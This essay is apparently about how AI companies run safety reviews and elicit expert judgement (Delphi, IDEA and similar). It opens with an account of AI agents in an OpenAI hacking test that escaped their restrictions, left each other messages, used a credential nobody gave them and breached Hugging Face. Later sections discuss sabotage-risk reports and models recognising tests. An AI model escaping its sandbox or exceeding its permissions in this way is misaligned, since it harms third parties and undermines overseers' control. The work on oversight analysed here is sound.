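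The published record offers more evidence of unclear responsibility. OpenAI says that agents' behaviour doesn't always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident, and that recognising it can take specialists in alignment, safety, security and training. A security responder who finds an agent scanning a network during a hacking test might conclude that the test requires this, while an alignment researcher might worry more about why agents are leaving each other messages.

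OpenAI's planned changes suggest the same cause. It will define which kinds of behaviour staff must escalate, which teams must take part in the response, and who can pause an activity or approve restarting it. It would need these rules less if staff had already known whom to tell and who could stop the tests. OpenAI doesn't mention the Safety Advisory Group in its account of the decisions on 27 June and 7 July. It says only that the investigation and remedial work later went through its established safety governance, which includes that group.

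The decision on 27 June needs a different explanation, because the responders knew about the message board and still didn't think the test had to stop. They may not have known about the internet access in May. They may also have assumed that a test should continue unless someone shows that it is dangerous. OpenAI has since reversed that assumption for the most serious alerts, and now expects staff to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

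OpenAI also says its current monitoring system, which examines the agents' reasoning and actions, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But an earlier alert helps only if the person who receives it recognises the danger and has the authority to act, and a monitoring tool had already raised an alert on 27 June, two weeks before the breach.

### Warnings about monitoring and the schedule

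Months before the attack, two employees warned executives by email that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing, according to DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn't Doing Enough About Security*, a reprint of a *New York Times* article from September 2026. Executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could be released on time. The employees said the company added no security measures in response.

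OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the company took safety concerns seriously and had internal channels for reporting them. He also said it recognised "a need to move faster" on security and had slowed some AI development. He didn't dispute the emails in the comments the newspaper published.

OpenAI's technical report supports part of what the employees said. In it, the company acknowledges that its monitoring of agents' reasoning had focused on staff who used models for coding, rather than on research work such as these tests, so the employees seem to have identified a real gap. Their emails are also the best evidence that deadlines mattered, since executives reportedly gave the schedule as their reason. But even if deadlines explain the thin monitoring, they don't necessarily explain why responders let the test continue on 27 June, or why leaders hadn't heard about the message board.

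David Robinson made a broader criticism after resigning from OpenAI in 2026. He had spent three and a half years at the company, helped draft its Preparedness Framework and overseen the safety reports for 12 model launches, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says 'time for trial and error is over'*. In an essay for *The Atlantic*, he objected to "iterative deployment", the practice of releasing systems and strengthening safeguards as problems emerge. Mint's *'No place to grow artificial minds'* quotes him as saying that the company's approach to safety starts with "unimpeded optimism about being able to solve problems as they arise".

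The two cases show why that optimism might suit some failures better than others. OpenAI could withdraw the GPT-4o update within days, although this didn't help anyone who had already followed the model's advice. It could not undo the intrusion at Hugging Face, which had never agreed to take part in the test. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company's safety culture is broken* reports that Robinson wants AI companies to learn from nuclear power and aviation, where engineers plan for failures and add backup protections before an accident.

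OpenAI replied that it makes sure its models "don't become more capable than we can safely manage and secure", and pauses training or holds back models when necessary. Robinson's experience makes him a well-informed critic of the company's priorities. But in the published extracts from his essay, he doesn't say who knew about the message board or why the tests resumed, so the extracts give only general support to an explanation based on culture and speed.

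*OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years*, a Reuters report carried by NDTV, describes similar earlier complaints. According to five people, staff had been taking security concerns to OpenAI's leaders and board since before ChatGPT came out in 2022. Some of them concluded that management cared more about keeping up with competitors. The complaints were mostly about the theft of company secrets, which OpenAI says it invests heavily in preventing. They make the reported reply about the schedule more plausible, but they are not evidence about the agents.

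### Could OpenAI have known?

OpenAI accepts that, with hindsight, some of the early signals could have led to an earlier response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* says that the company "missed and failed to act on" several of them. According to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'a yapay zeka modellerinin geliştirme sürecindeki güvenlik eksiklikleri nedeniyle dava açıldı*, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, argues in a lawsuit that the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI chose to run models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed test environment without enough supervision.

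In hindsight, it is easy to pick three signals out of everything staff saw that summer. OpenAI doesn't say how many other alerts its responders handled between May and July. If they had investigated hundreds of harmless ones, letting a hacking test continue on 27 June may have been a reasonable mistake.

Hindsight also makes it easy to speak of a company as if it were one person. *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) states in its summary that OpenAI saw models escaping in late May and let the evaluation run. In OpenAI's account, one team saw the behaviour in May, and on-call staff decided a month later that a test could continue. Nothing published shows that the on-call staff knew what the team had seen.

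The decision to resume on 7 July is harder to excuse. The agents had reached the internet by 26 May, and by 5 July responders had found that the server was compromised. Even without predicting an attack on Hugging Face in particular, people could see that agents that had already escaped their restrictions might do so again. Criticizing the leaders for not knowing about the message board does not rely on hindsight either, because the information already existed inside the company when they made the decision.

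These conclusions depend heavily on what OpenAI chose to publish, because it wrote the main account of each case. It also had legal reasons to word the second account carefully. As Axios notes, Alabama's attorney general had subpoenaed the company days before the technical report came out. Mowshowitz (2026) complains in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* that the report includes essentially none of the employees' reasoning. The two employees who told the *New York Times* about their emails did so anonymously. The newspaper is suing OpenAI over copyright, though its reporters did see the emails.

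Further testimony may be hard to get. In autumn 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety employees, two of whom helped investigate the Hugging Face attack. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that they described a "chilling effect" on their former colleagues and said OpenAI had punished them for speaking out about safety or working with outside researchers. OpenAI denies this and says they broke its rules on handling sensitive information. Whoever is right, employees who remember the events of May and June now have a reason to be careful about what they say. The May team's messages and the on-call staff's notes from 27 June would show whether anyone tried to warn the leaders, but OpenAI included neither in its report.

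## How to collect judgements before people confer

OpenAI's leaders apparently restarted the cybersecurity tests in July 2026 without knowing that other staff had seen the agents' message board. They might have learned this from a short form, if everyone who had worked with the agents had filled it in before anyone discussed the restart. Elicitation procedures likewise collect each person's judgement before colleagues can influence it. They differ in how long the judgement stays private and what the group does with it afterwards.

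### Four protocols

The Delphi technique dates from the late 1940s, when researchers at RAND, an American research institute, wanted a systematic way to collect expert opinion on subjects such as future technology. It usually works like this:

1. A facilitator sends the same questions to a panel of experts, who don't meet.
2. Each expert answers alone and gives reasons.
3. The facilitator summarises the answers, for example as a median and the range of the middle half, and sends the summary back with the reasons but without names.
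4. Each expert keeps or revises the first answer. The facilitator repeats the last two steps until the answers settle, then reports the final median.

The experts never learn who gave which answer, so a vice-president's estimate counts for no more than a tester's, and nobody has to back down in public. But the facilitator has a lot of power. OTexts' *The Delphi method* points out that the facilitator has to pass on the important information when experts don't meet, and that doing this well can greatly improve the chance of success.

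A group can't solve a hidden profile if the facilitator sends back only numbers. The three reviewers who each knew of one warning would all answer 20 percent and receive a median of 20 percent with no spread, so the exercise would end after one round. If the facilitator also circulates their reasons, each reviewer learns of the other two warnings.

The nominal group technique brings people into one room but restricts how they talk. Members first write down their ideas silently and privately. The facilitator then goes round the table, taking one idea from each person at a time and writing it where everyone can see it, until the lists run out. Nobody debates the ideas at this stage, but everyone can see who contributed which one. The group then discusses each item long enough to understand it, and members rank the items or vote on them in secret.

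Turn-taking is the useful part for a safety review. In the earlier committee example, an item that only one member knew came up 30 percent of the time, because she had to choose to raise it. If she has written it down beforehand and has to read out her list, she will nearly always raise it, unless she leaves it off on purpose.

IDEA stands for investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate. Each member investigates the question alone and gives four numbers: the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, a best estimate, and her confidence that the truth lies within the range. The facilitator shows the group all the answers without names. Members discuss why the answers differ, which may reveal that two people read the question differently, but they don't have to reach agreement. Each then gives a second estimate in private, and the facilitator combines these with a formula.

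Members choose their own confidence levels, so the facilitator has to make the ranges comparable. Suppose a reviewer expects 4 incidents and is 60 percent confident that the number will be between 2 and 10. To get a 90 percent range, the facilitator multiplies the distance from the best estimate to each end by 90/60, or 1.5. The lower end becomes 4 − (1.5 × 2) = 1, and the upper end becomes 4 + (1.5 × 6) = 13. This scaling is crude and can give impossible values, such as a negative number of incidents, which the facilitator has to replace with zero.

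The Sheffield framework, often called SHELF, elicits a whole probability distribution from each expert. Each expert privately gives a plausible range, then a median (the value that the truth is equally likely to fall above or below), then the points that divide each half into two equally likely parts. The facilitator fits a curve to each expert's answers and shows all the curves to the group. The experts discuss the curves, then try to agree on one distribution that a rational, impartial observer might hold after hearing everything they said.

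| Protocol | What stays private | What the group sees | Final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi | Who gave which answer, throughout | A summary of answers and reasons after each round | Usually the median of the last round |
| Nominal group technique | The first lists, until members read them out, and the votes | Every idea and who contributed it | A count of secret votes or rankings |
| IDEA | Who gave which estimate | The first estimates, without names, and an open discussion | A formula applied to the second private estimates |
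| Sheffield framework | Each distribution, until everyone has finished | All the distributions and an open discussion | One distribution that the group agrees on |

Rank and conformity can affect the Sheffield framework most, because the group has to reach agreement aloud. A skilled facilitator can limit this, and the observer gives a junior member a polite way to disagree with a senior one ("would someone with no stake in the launch believe that?"). For most release decisions, though, IDEA seems a better fit, because people can question each other's evidence and still give their final answers privately. Under any of these protocols, five colleagues who know each other well can often guess who wrote what, which weakens anonymity.

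### Evidence on accuracy

Delphi has the longest record. *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool* (Rowe and Wright, 1999) reviewed studies that compared it with other methods. Delphi groups did better than "statistical groups", in which people answer separately and a researcher averages the answers, in 12 studies and worse in two, with two ties. They did better than ordinary discussion groups in five studies and worse in one, also with two ties.

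The first result is much firmer than the second. If the methods being compared were equally good and each study with a winner were a coin toss, Delphi would win at least 12 of 14 studies about 0.6 percent of the time, and at least five of six about 11 percent of the time. Its advantage over an ordinary meeting could therefore plausibly be luck. Counting wins also ignores the size of each study and how much Delphi won by.

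In ten experiments that began in 1968, 14 groups of university students answered almanac-style questions. More often than not, face-to-face discussion made a group's estimates less accurate.

Rowe and Wright found no consistent evidence that Delphi outperforms other structured procedures, so a company that already uses the nominal group technique or IDEA has little reason to switch to Delphi. There is less evidence for IDEA. When Hemming and colleagues used it to forecast events on the Great Barrier Reef, the pooled answers were almost always better than individual ones, and the second round improved them further. This supports pooling and revising answers, but it doesn't show that IDEA would beat a Delphi with the same people.

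These results may carry over only partly to AI review. Revising helps most when the people who know least change their judgements the most, and safety reviewers seldom get feedback that would show how much they know. Researchers have also often tested simplified versions of Delphi with students instead of experts, so a careful exercise with specialists might do better or worse than the experiments suggest.

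### Writing a question that events can answer

None of these protocols can compensate for a bad question. "Is this model safe?" combines a prediction with a decision about what risk to accept. Two reviewers could both expect five incidents per million uses and still answer differently because only one considers that rate tolerable. They may also have different harms, groups of users or time periods in mind, since "safe" doesn't specify any of these.

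A question that someone can later score names an event, a population, a period and a condition, and asks for a range as well as a best estimate. One of the three reviewers had heard that the model used a password nobody gave it. Her worry could become this question:

*Suppose the company releases the model to paying customers with the safeguards it has described. In the first 90 days, in how many of every million agent sessions will the model use a login credential that nobody gave it?*

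| Part of the question | What it settles | In this example |
|---|---|---|
| Event | What counts, and who decides | The model uses a credential nobody gave it, and two investigators confirm this from the logs |
| Population | Where to look | Agent sessions run by paying customers |
| Period | When to count | The first 90 days after release |
| Condition | What has to be true for the question to apply | The company releases the model with the safeguards described |
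| Answer | How uncertain the reviewer is | Lowest and highest plausible numbers, best estimate, and confidence in the range |

A reviewer might answer "between 1 and 60, best estimate 8, and I'm 80 percent confident". Ninety days later, the company can check her answer. One answer shows little about her judgement, but if she gives 20 such ranges and only ten contain the true value, she is overconfident and should widen her ranges.

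The company still has to decide how it will find the events. If investigators read only the sessions that an automated monitor flags, and the monitor catches half of the events, the official count will be half the true one. Reviewers need to know which of these two counts they are forecasting.

If reviewers predict that a release will be a disaster and the company cancels it, nobody learns whether they were right. The only questions that get scored are therefore about releases that somebody thought acceptable. It makes sense to also ask a question that will have an answer whether or not the release goes ahead, such as how many of the next 2,000 internal test runs will show the same behaviour.

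Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that AI companies don't routinely make structured, standardised claims about risk that others can cleanly verify or falsify. For example, Anthropic published a report in 2025 on sabotage risk, the risk that a model acts against its developer or users in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe. The company claimed that Claude Opus 4 could not reliably hide its reasoning on "complex" tasks. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) objected that the claim didn't specify how complex, and suggested stating the length of task that the model couldn't complete while covering its tracks.

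Wording can change the message even when nobody disputes the number. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes Anthropic's public statement in August 2026 that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the central estimate in the private version was just under two, and Anthropic thought it plausible that the true figure was above two. Readers of the public version learned that the estimate was below two, but not how close to two it was. A best estimate with a range would have shown both.

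A precise question can measure the wrong thing. The company could go 90 days without a misused password and still suffer a failure that nobody thought to ask about. Each form should therefore end with an open question about what the other questions have missed.

### Keep observations and verdicts apart

In Delphi, IDEA and the Sheffield framework, participants see each other's estimates at some point. This may help when they are estimating a quantity, but it can hurt when each person has different evidence.

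Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt (2010), in *Knowing others' preferences degrades the quality of group decisions*, ran four experiments with hidden profiles. In the first three, some participants received invented information about which option the other members preferred, and others received none. Those who received it were less likely to find the right answer because they paid less attention to the information exchanged afterwards.

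The British Psychological Society describes a similar result in groups that held actual discussions. Groups that began by stating their preferred candidates were far worse at sharing the necessary information. Mojzisch told the society that 90 percent of group discussions start this way.

The effect could be large in a safety review. Suppose each of the three reviewers normally has a 90 percent chance of properly taking in any one warning from a colleague. A reviewer then takes in both colleagues' warnings 81 percent of the time (0.9²). When she does, with the likelihood ratios used earlier, her probability that the model is unsafe rises from 20 percent to 80 percent. If she first hears that both colleagues think the model is probably safe, and her chance of taking in each warning drops to 50 percent, she takes in both only 25 percent of the time, even though the evidence is the same.

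A company can avoid this by collecting observations and verdicts on separate forms. The observation form asks what the reviewer saw: the behaviour, when and where it occurred, how many runs she looked at, whether anyone has reproduced it, and where others can find the transcript. The verdict form asks for her probability or range and her recommendation. The order matters:

1. Every reviewer fills in the observation form, then the verdict form, alone.
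2. The facilitator circulates all the observations and keeps the verdicts back.
3. Reviewers read the observations, ask questions about them and look at the transcripts they find most important.
4. Each reviewer fills in a second verdict form alone.
5. The facilitator shows the group both sets of verdicts, and the discussion of what to do begins.

Reviewers should fill in the observation form before giving a verdict, because people more readily remember facts that support what they have already decided. Some observations will still contain judgements. "The model deceived the user" is partly a verdict, whereas "the model said it had run the tests, and the log contains no test run" lets others judge for themselves. The facilitator can send back loaded wording but will probably miss some of it.

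Keeping the first verdicts also lets the company see how much the evidence changed the reviewers' minds. If all three reviewers go from 20 to 80 percent after step 3, the decision-maker learns that the observations mattered a lot. If no estimates change, either the observations added little or nobody read them, and a facilitator can ask the reviewers which it was.

This procedure is an inference from laboratory experiments. It takes longer than a meeting, so a reviewer who has seen something urgent shouldn't wait until step 5 to report it, and a company needs a separate way to stop a test immediately. The procedure can also miss what people know if they don't receive the form. If nobody had sent one to OpenAI's May team, the discussion would have left out the message board.

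### Anchoring on the developer's case

In a typical review, the reviewers start by reading a conclusion someone else has written, such as a developer's report arguing that the risk is low. Even if the reviewers never speak to each other, they all begin from the same opinion.

People who see a number or conclusion first tend to adjust too little away from it, which psychologists call anchoring. Suppose three reviewers would estimate the chance of a serious incident at 2, 5 and 11 percent from the evidence alone, an average of 6. If they first read the developer's estimate of 1 percent and each ends up halfway between it and their own view, their estimates become 1.5, 3 and 6 percent, an average of 3.5. The gap between the highest and lowest estimates also halves, from 9 percentage points to 4.5, so the reviewers look more certain as well as less worried.

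Reviewers can be right to move towards the developer's estimate, because the developer knows things that outsiders don't. But when they read the developer's conclusion first, nobody can tell afterwards how much of their agreement came from that and how much from the evidence. A reviewer who writes down her own estimate before opening the report can at least see how far she changed it after reading.

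A written case also anchors reviewers on its list of topics. They check the claims in front of them and may not ask which claims are missing. The remedy is a separate assessment, in which reviewers choose the question and gather the evidence themselves. The nonprofit METR has done both kinds of work for Anthropic, and its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists METR's reviews of developers' assessments separately from its own assessments.

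#### Reviewing the written case

METR's first review appeared in October 2025 and covered Anthropic's report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. The report considered nine ways sabotage could lead to a catastrophe. METR worked through it claim by claim, agreed with 14 of the 16 claims it assessed, and mostly agreed with the other two. It concluded that the risk was low.

The review was more thorough than that score suggests. METR sent Anthropic a checklist of the assumptions its review needed to rely on and asked the company to confirm or explain each one. In one answer, Anthropic said that training had put negligible pressure on the model's chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Such pressure can teach a model to write innocent-looking reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated and found evidence it had missed that the pressure might not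 have been negligible. It then changed parts of the report.

METR also wanted to interview employees who hadn't seen their employer's answers, which is a good way to get an independent judgement. Anthropic put out an open call for volunteers, and METR could contact the volunteers and other employees privately. It interviewed one employee before publication and noticed no substantial inconsistencies, though one interview can't confirm very much.

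An earlier draft of METR's review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones, and the final version listed three and nine. The drop probably reflects a better report, since METR says Anthropic had dealt with many of its points. But a reader who sees only the final versions sees less disagreement than there was. In 2026, METR instead published its original reviews alongside updated ones and advised readers to use the originals, which is equivalent to keeping the first-round forms.

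In March 2026 METR reviewed a new sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6. It agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, but thought several of the supporting claims were weak without more analysis. It worried most that the model might have recognised the alignment tests as tests.

By May the disagreement was sharper. Anthropic had argued, based partly on a survey of staff who used Opus 4.6, that there was very little risk of the model causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR found that this section of the report did not adequately support its conclusion. The survey had too few respondents, overly coarse answer options and poor framing. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no" and overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it.

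METR agreed that the risk was very low, but it would probably have disagreed on Anthropic's evidence alone. It relied instead on its own tests of Opus 4.6 and on the absence of public reports that the model had automated any important field. A verdict form with a single "agree" box would not show that a reviewer had accepted the conclusion but rejected the argument for it.

In both 2026 reviews, METR was reassured partly because weeks of public use after Anthropic released Opus 4.6 had brought no major incidents. A group that has to decide before release doesn't have that evidence, so a weak written case is a much bigger problem for them.

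#### Building a separate assessment

METR began making its own assessments in early 2026. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examined the risk from misaligned AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. From 12 August to 29 October, METR studied how fast Anthropic was improving its models, with access to internal data and interviews with staff.

Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR judged Anthropic to be improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. A calculation from Anthropic's own benchmark index gave 1.9 times, and Anthropic had published 1.7 in the documentation for its Haiku 5.5 model. METR's number was higher because it included data from models that Anthropic had not yet released. A reviewer who checked only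 the published arithmetic could have found no errors and still missed this difference in the data.

The same assessment shows how unreliable informal elicitation can be. In casual Slack polls, Anthropic employees estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. According to Infobae, METR treated the answers as very weak evidence because people had put little effort into them and one person's speed-up is not the same as the company's. For instance, if a tenth of a project's time is spent waiting for computers, someone who does everything else 12 times faster finishes the project only about 5.7 times faster.

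METR also reviewed Anthropic's written case on the same subject, with access to the extra data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models had been low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. This disagreement is more useful than a general complaint about rigour because a company may have to act when a model crosses a threshold.

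By contrast, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had only Anthropic's own report to work from in their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which they describe as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it removed nothing and the reviewers kept their conclusions.

Even with wider access, METR doesn't have independent evidence, because it reached its own conclusions largely from Anthropic's records. Readers have even less evidence. METR says in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, replied that METR had complete independence to reach its own conclusions. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*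 (2026), he accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but said that publishing the causes of the speed-up could help others go faster.

Three weeks before METR published that assessment, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started to give a METR team access similar to an employee's. This separate arrangement may go further. A team with that much access could try the order suggested above and write down what it expects to find before it reads Anthropic's conclusions.

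### Elicitation on AI risk

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. Eleven were sceptics, nine of them "superforecasters" with a strong record of predicting world events. The other eleven were concerned experts, whom the institute found through the charitable funder Open Philanthropy and the effective altruism community.

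The participants spent eight weeks reading, forecasting and arguing, online and in video calls. The median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31. The institute defined a catastrophe as either human extinction or a collapse that kept the world economy below $1 trillion a year, or the population below one million, for at least a million years.

| Median chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 | Start | End |
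|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Concerned participants | 25% | 20% |

The sceptics' estimates hardly changed, and the debate had less effect on the concerned participants' estimates than it seems. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates attributed this to the attention that policymakers and the public had given to AI risk since the release of GPT-4.

Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so inattention probably didn't cause the disagreement, even though everyone knew from the start which camp held which view. The groups seem to have disagreed about what counts as evidence. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly and distrusted arguments with many theoretical steps, while the concerned group gave such arguments more weight.

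The participants also looked for "cruxes", questions with an answer by 2030 that would change people's minds. The institute gives the example of a sceptic who puts the risk at 1 percent and thinks a certain event has a 20 percent chance of happening. If it happens, her estimate rises to 3.37 percent, and if not, it falls to 0.41 percent. The average of the two, weighted by their probabilities, is still 1 percent:

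(0.2 × 3.37) + (0.8 × 0.41) ≈ 1.

A good crux is a question where those two numbers are far apart. One of the best the participants found was whether METR or a similar group would discover that AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown. Even learning the answer to that question would be expected to narrow the gap between the two sides by only about 5 percent, from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

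The sceptics said that real demonstrations of dangerous capabilities would change their minds, and a company can test for such capabilities. Before a safety review, each reviewer could write down which test result would most change their view, and the company could run those tests. Reviewers should also find it easier to agree about one model over the next 90 days than people do about the year 2100, though no one has shown this.

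Careful wording didn't remove every misunderstanding. One reader commented under the institute's summary that the focus on extinction confused him, because he thought extinction perhaps a fifth as likely as extremely bad outcomes in general. The two camps were much closer on a broader question about severe harm from AI over the next thousand years, including a large fall in population or very low well-being. The sceptics gave a median of 30 percent and the concerned group 40 percent.

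SaferAI, a French nonprofit, works on the narrower problem of turning a test score into an estimate of risk. Experts can estimate how much a model that solves 60 percent of a set of hacking exercises would help an attacker at each step of an attack, since the score itself isn't the probability that the model will cause harm. Suppose an attack has three steps, and a criminal who reaches each step succeeds at it 50, 40 and 50 percent of the time, so the whole attack works 10 percent of the time. If experts think the model would raise the second figure to 60 percent, the total rises to 15 percent.

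Breaking the question into steps shows where experts disagree, and a later test can check one step without waiting for a real attack. This method doesn't help if the experts have left out a step or a whole type of attack. Because they all start from the same benchmark score, a flaw in the benchmark affects every answer.

Researchers have also proposed using Delphi for safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is acceptably safe. Panellists would estimate how confident to be in each claim that rests directly on evidence. In some proposals, language models would serve as the panellists, so that a company could repeat the exercise cheaply and keep every stated reason.

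Twenty copies of one model are a poor substitute for twenty people, however. If each copy is typically off by 10 percentage points and their errors have a correlation of 0.9, the average of their answers is still typically off by 9.5 points. Different models might do better, but developers train many of them on similar text. If a panel of models has to judge a claim about a model much like themselves, they will probably share its blind spots. Models could be more useful before the human panel meets, to look for vague questions or for observations that nobody has mentioned in a verdict.

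## How to assign experts and run the discussion

An observation form can only collect what reviewers have seen, and nobody has time to examine everything about a large model. A company has to decide who reads the transcripts and who goes through the alerts. It also has to decide whether to tell the rest of the group who is reading what. Experiments suggest that telling them makes a considerable difference.

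### Telling everyone who knows what

In *Expert Roles and Information Exchange During Discussion*, Stasser et al. (1995) had people read a murder mystery and then meet in groups of three to name the killer. Each group had all the clues, but each member's copy of the story lacked some of the critical ones. The researchers told some groups which member had extra information about each suspect. Those groups brought up more of the unshared clues and were more likely to name the right suspect. Stewart and Stasser (1995) reported similar benefits from expert roles in another experiment.

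Other participants learned only privately that they would get more information about a particular suspect, and this didn't help. An expert may wait for somebody to ask her, and nobody will ask if they don't know what she has read. In July 2026, OpenAI's leaders could have asked about the agents' message board before restarting the tests, but they would have needed to know which staff had been watching the agents.

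Baumann and Bonner (2013), in *Is Your Team Using Its Biggest Resource?*, likewise report that groups discuss information more thoroughly, and weigh it more appropriately, when all the members know who is an expert at what. Naming only one expert is less useful. In a related experiment where some groups had one expert, identifying the expert led that person to share more, but the experts did not get other members to contribute more. If a chair introduces only "our cybersecurity expert", the group may hear a lot about cybersecurity and little about the odd transcript, so every reviewer needs a subject.

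Publicly assigning someone a role may also make it easier for them to speak. According to *The Collective Preference for Shared Information*, people the group already sees as capable, such as leaders and experts, discuss unshared information more than others do because they don't need to repeat familiar facts to look competent. A junior tester could find it somewhat easier to raise such information if the chair introduces her as the person who has read all the transcripts.

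Expert roles could backfire if reviewers compete with each other. In a 2009 study, Toma and Butera found that competition led group members to withhold information that only they had, but not information the whole group had. If two teams are competing for computing power and only one of them has read the evidence about its own system, its expert role lets it control what the others hear. Having a second reader from outside that team makes withholding harder.

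Identifying the experts can also cause problems if other members hold more power. *When Power and Expertise Collide, How Do Groups Decide?* (2024) reports that people thought a group less fair and less likely to succeed when they knew that its most powerful members were not its best performers. Accurate feedback made people better at spotting expertise. A company could provide such feedback by scoring reviewers' past forecasts, and could use the same scores to weight their judgements.

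### How many people should read each item?

In the earlier committee example, a second reader raised the chance that an item comes up from 30 to 51 percent, and a third would raise it to 66. But reading time is limited. Suppose six reviewers can each study four items, which makes 24 readings in all:

| Readers per item | Items covered | Chance that a covered item comes up | Items expected to come up |
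|---|---|---|---|
| One | 24 | 30% | 7.2 |
| Two | 12 | 51% | 6.1 |
| Three | 8 | 66% | 5.3 |

If all the items mattered equally, the company should give each of them one reader. The first reader adds 30 percentage points to an item's chance of coming up, while a second adds only 21. A second reader is worthwhile if the item is important enough to justify leaving another one unread. If *V* is the value of hearing about the important item and *v* the value of hearing about the other one, that means

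0.21 × *V* > 0.30 × *v*,

so the important item has to matter at least 1.43 times as much. A third reader adds 14.7 points, so the item would have to matter about twice as much (0.30/0.147 = 2.04). Two readers for each critical item and one for everything else is therefore a sensible starting rule, with a third reader only in exceptional cases.

The calculation changes if reviewers read out their observations in turn. If each then mentions an item 95 percent of the time, a second reader raises the chance that it comes up by less than five percentage points. She is still useful because she may notice something the first reader missed, and she can back up a colleague whom the others doubt.

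The matrix below applies this rule to five reviewers who each have time for two items. Nobody judges their own work, and the outside evaluator may not read private user data.

| Evidence | Test engineer | Monitoring engineer | Alignment researcher | Security researcher | Outside evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failed test runs (critical) | Conflict: wrote the grader | | | Reads | Reads |
| Red-team transcripts (critical) | Reads | | Reads | | |
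| Monitoring alerts (critical) | | Conflict: runs the monitor | Reads | Reads | |
| Staff reports (critical) | | Reads | | | Reads |
| User trial | Reads | | | | No access |
| Safeguard tests | | Reads | | | |

If any one reviewer is ill on the day of the meeting, every critical item still has a reader. Some items also share a reader, which makes them easier to connect. The alignment researcher reads both the transcripts and the alerts, so she might notice that an alert came from the same session as a strange transcript. But the four critical items form six pairs, and only three share a reader, so the group has to make the other connections in discussion.

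The matrix alone won't ensure that the critical items are discussed. If each of an item's two readers mentions it only 30 percent of the time, all four critical items come up in 7 percent of meetings (0.51⁴). If each reader mentions it 95 percent of the time, all four come up in 99 percent. The chair should therefore give everyone the matrix before the meeting and use it as the agenda.

Whoever fills in the matrix also has to find out about conflicts of interest first. TERA's *Peer Review Participant Roles* describes how the organisation does this for panels that review risk assessments. Its staff choose 8 to 12 scientists with the necessary expertise and a balance of employers. Each panel member signs a disclosure of conflicts and biases, agrees to give their own opinion rather than their employer's, and prepares comments before the meeting. At an AI company, the disclosure could include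 shares in the company, a bonus that depends on the launch, and any role in building the system or its tests.

### Roles from earthquake studies

The test engineer shouldn't judge her own tests, but she knows more about them than anyone else in the room. Earthquake scientists handle this by giving people different roles. Their process dates from the 1990s, and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) uses it to assess the danger earthquakes pose to nuclear plants.

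NRC's *Updated Implementation Guidelines for SSHAC Hazard Studies* traces the SSHAC process to two large studies in the 1980s that used expert judgement to estimate the earthquake hazard at nuclear sites in the central and eastern United States. The experts within each study differed significantly, and so did the average results of the two studies. The NRC and two partners then sponsored a project to recommend how such studies should use experts. The process is named after the group that did this work, the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC).

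| Role in a SSHAC study | What the person does | Possible counterpart in an AI review |
|---|---|---|
| Resource expert | Supplies and explains data without arguing for a conclusion | The engineer who runs the monitor and knows what it misses |
| Proponent expert | Argues for a particular model of the hazard | A researcher who argues that the safeguards are sufficient, or one who argues that the model is hiding mistakes |
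| Evaluator | Judges the whole range of defensible views | The panel members who estimate the risk |
| Participatory peer reviewer | Checks the work while the study is still going on | An outside auditor who follows the review from the start |

Most AI reviews already have proponents, since the team that built a model usually thinks it is ready. Problems arise when the same people also act as evaluators. A product manager can be very useful as an open advocate for release, because everyone knows to treat what he says as advocacy. In a small company, one person may have to take two roles, and should then say which one she is speaking in.

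Evaluators don't have to agree on which proponent is right. They try to represent what the NRC calls the "center, body, and range" of technically defensible interpretations, meaning the central estimate, the spread of likely values around it, and how far the defensible extremes go. Suppose that evaluators hear three explanations for the model that used a password nobody gave it:

| Explanation | Weight | Expected cases per million sessions |
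|---|---|---|
| A fault in the test environment exposed the password | 60% | 1 |
| The model looks for passwords when it gets stuck | 30% | 20 |
| The model does this routinely on long tasks | 10% | 200 |

The weighted average is (0.6 × 1) + (0.3 × 20) + (0.1 × 200) = 26.6 cases per million. A group that adopted the most popular explanation would report 1. About three quarters of the expected cases come from the explanation that the evaluators consider least likely, so a group that drops it to reach agreement omits most of the risk from its estimate.

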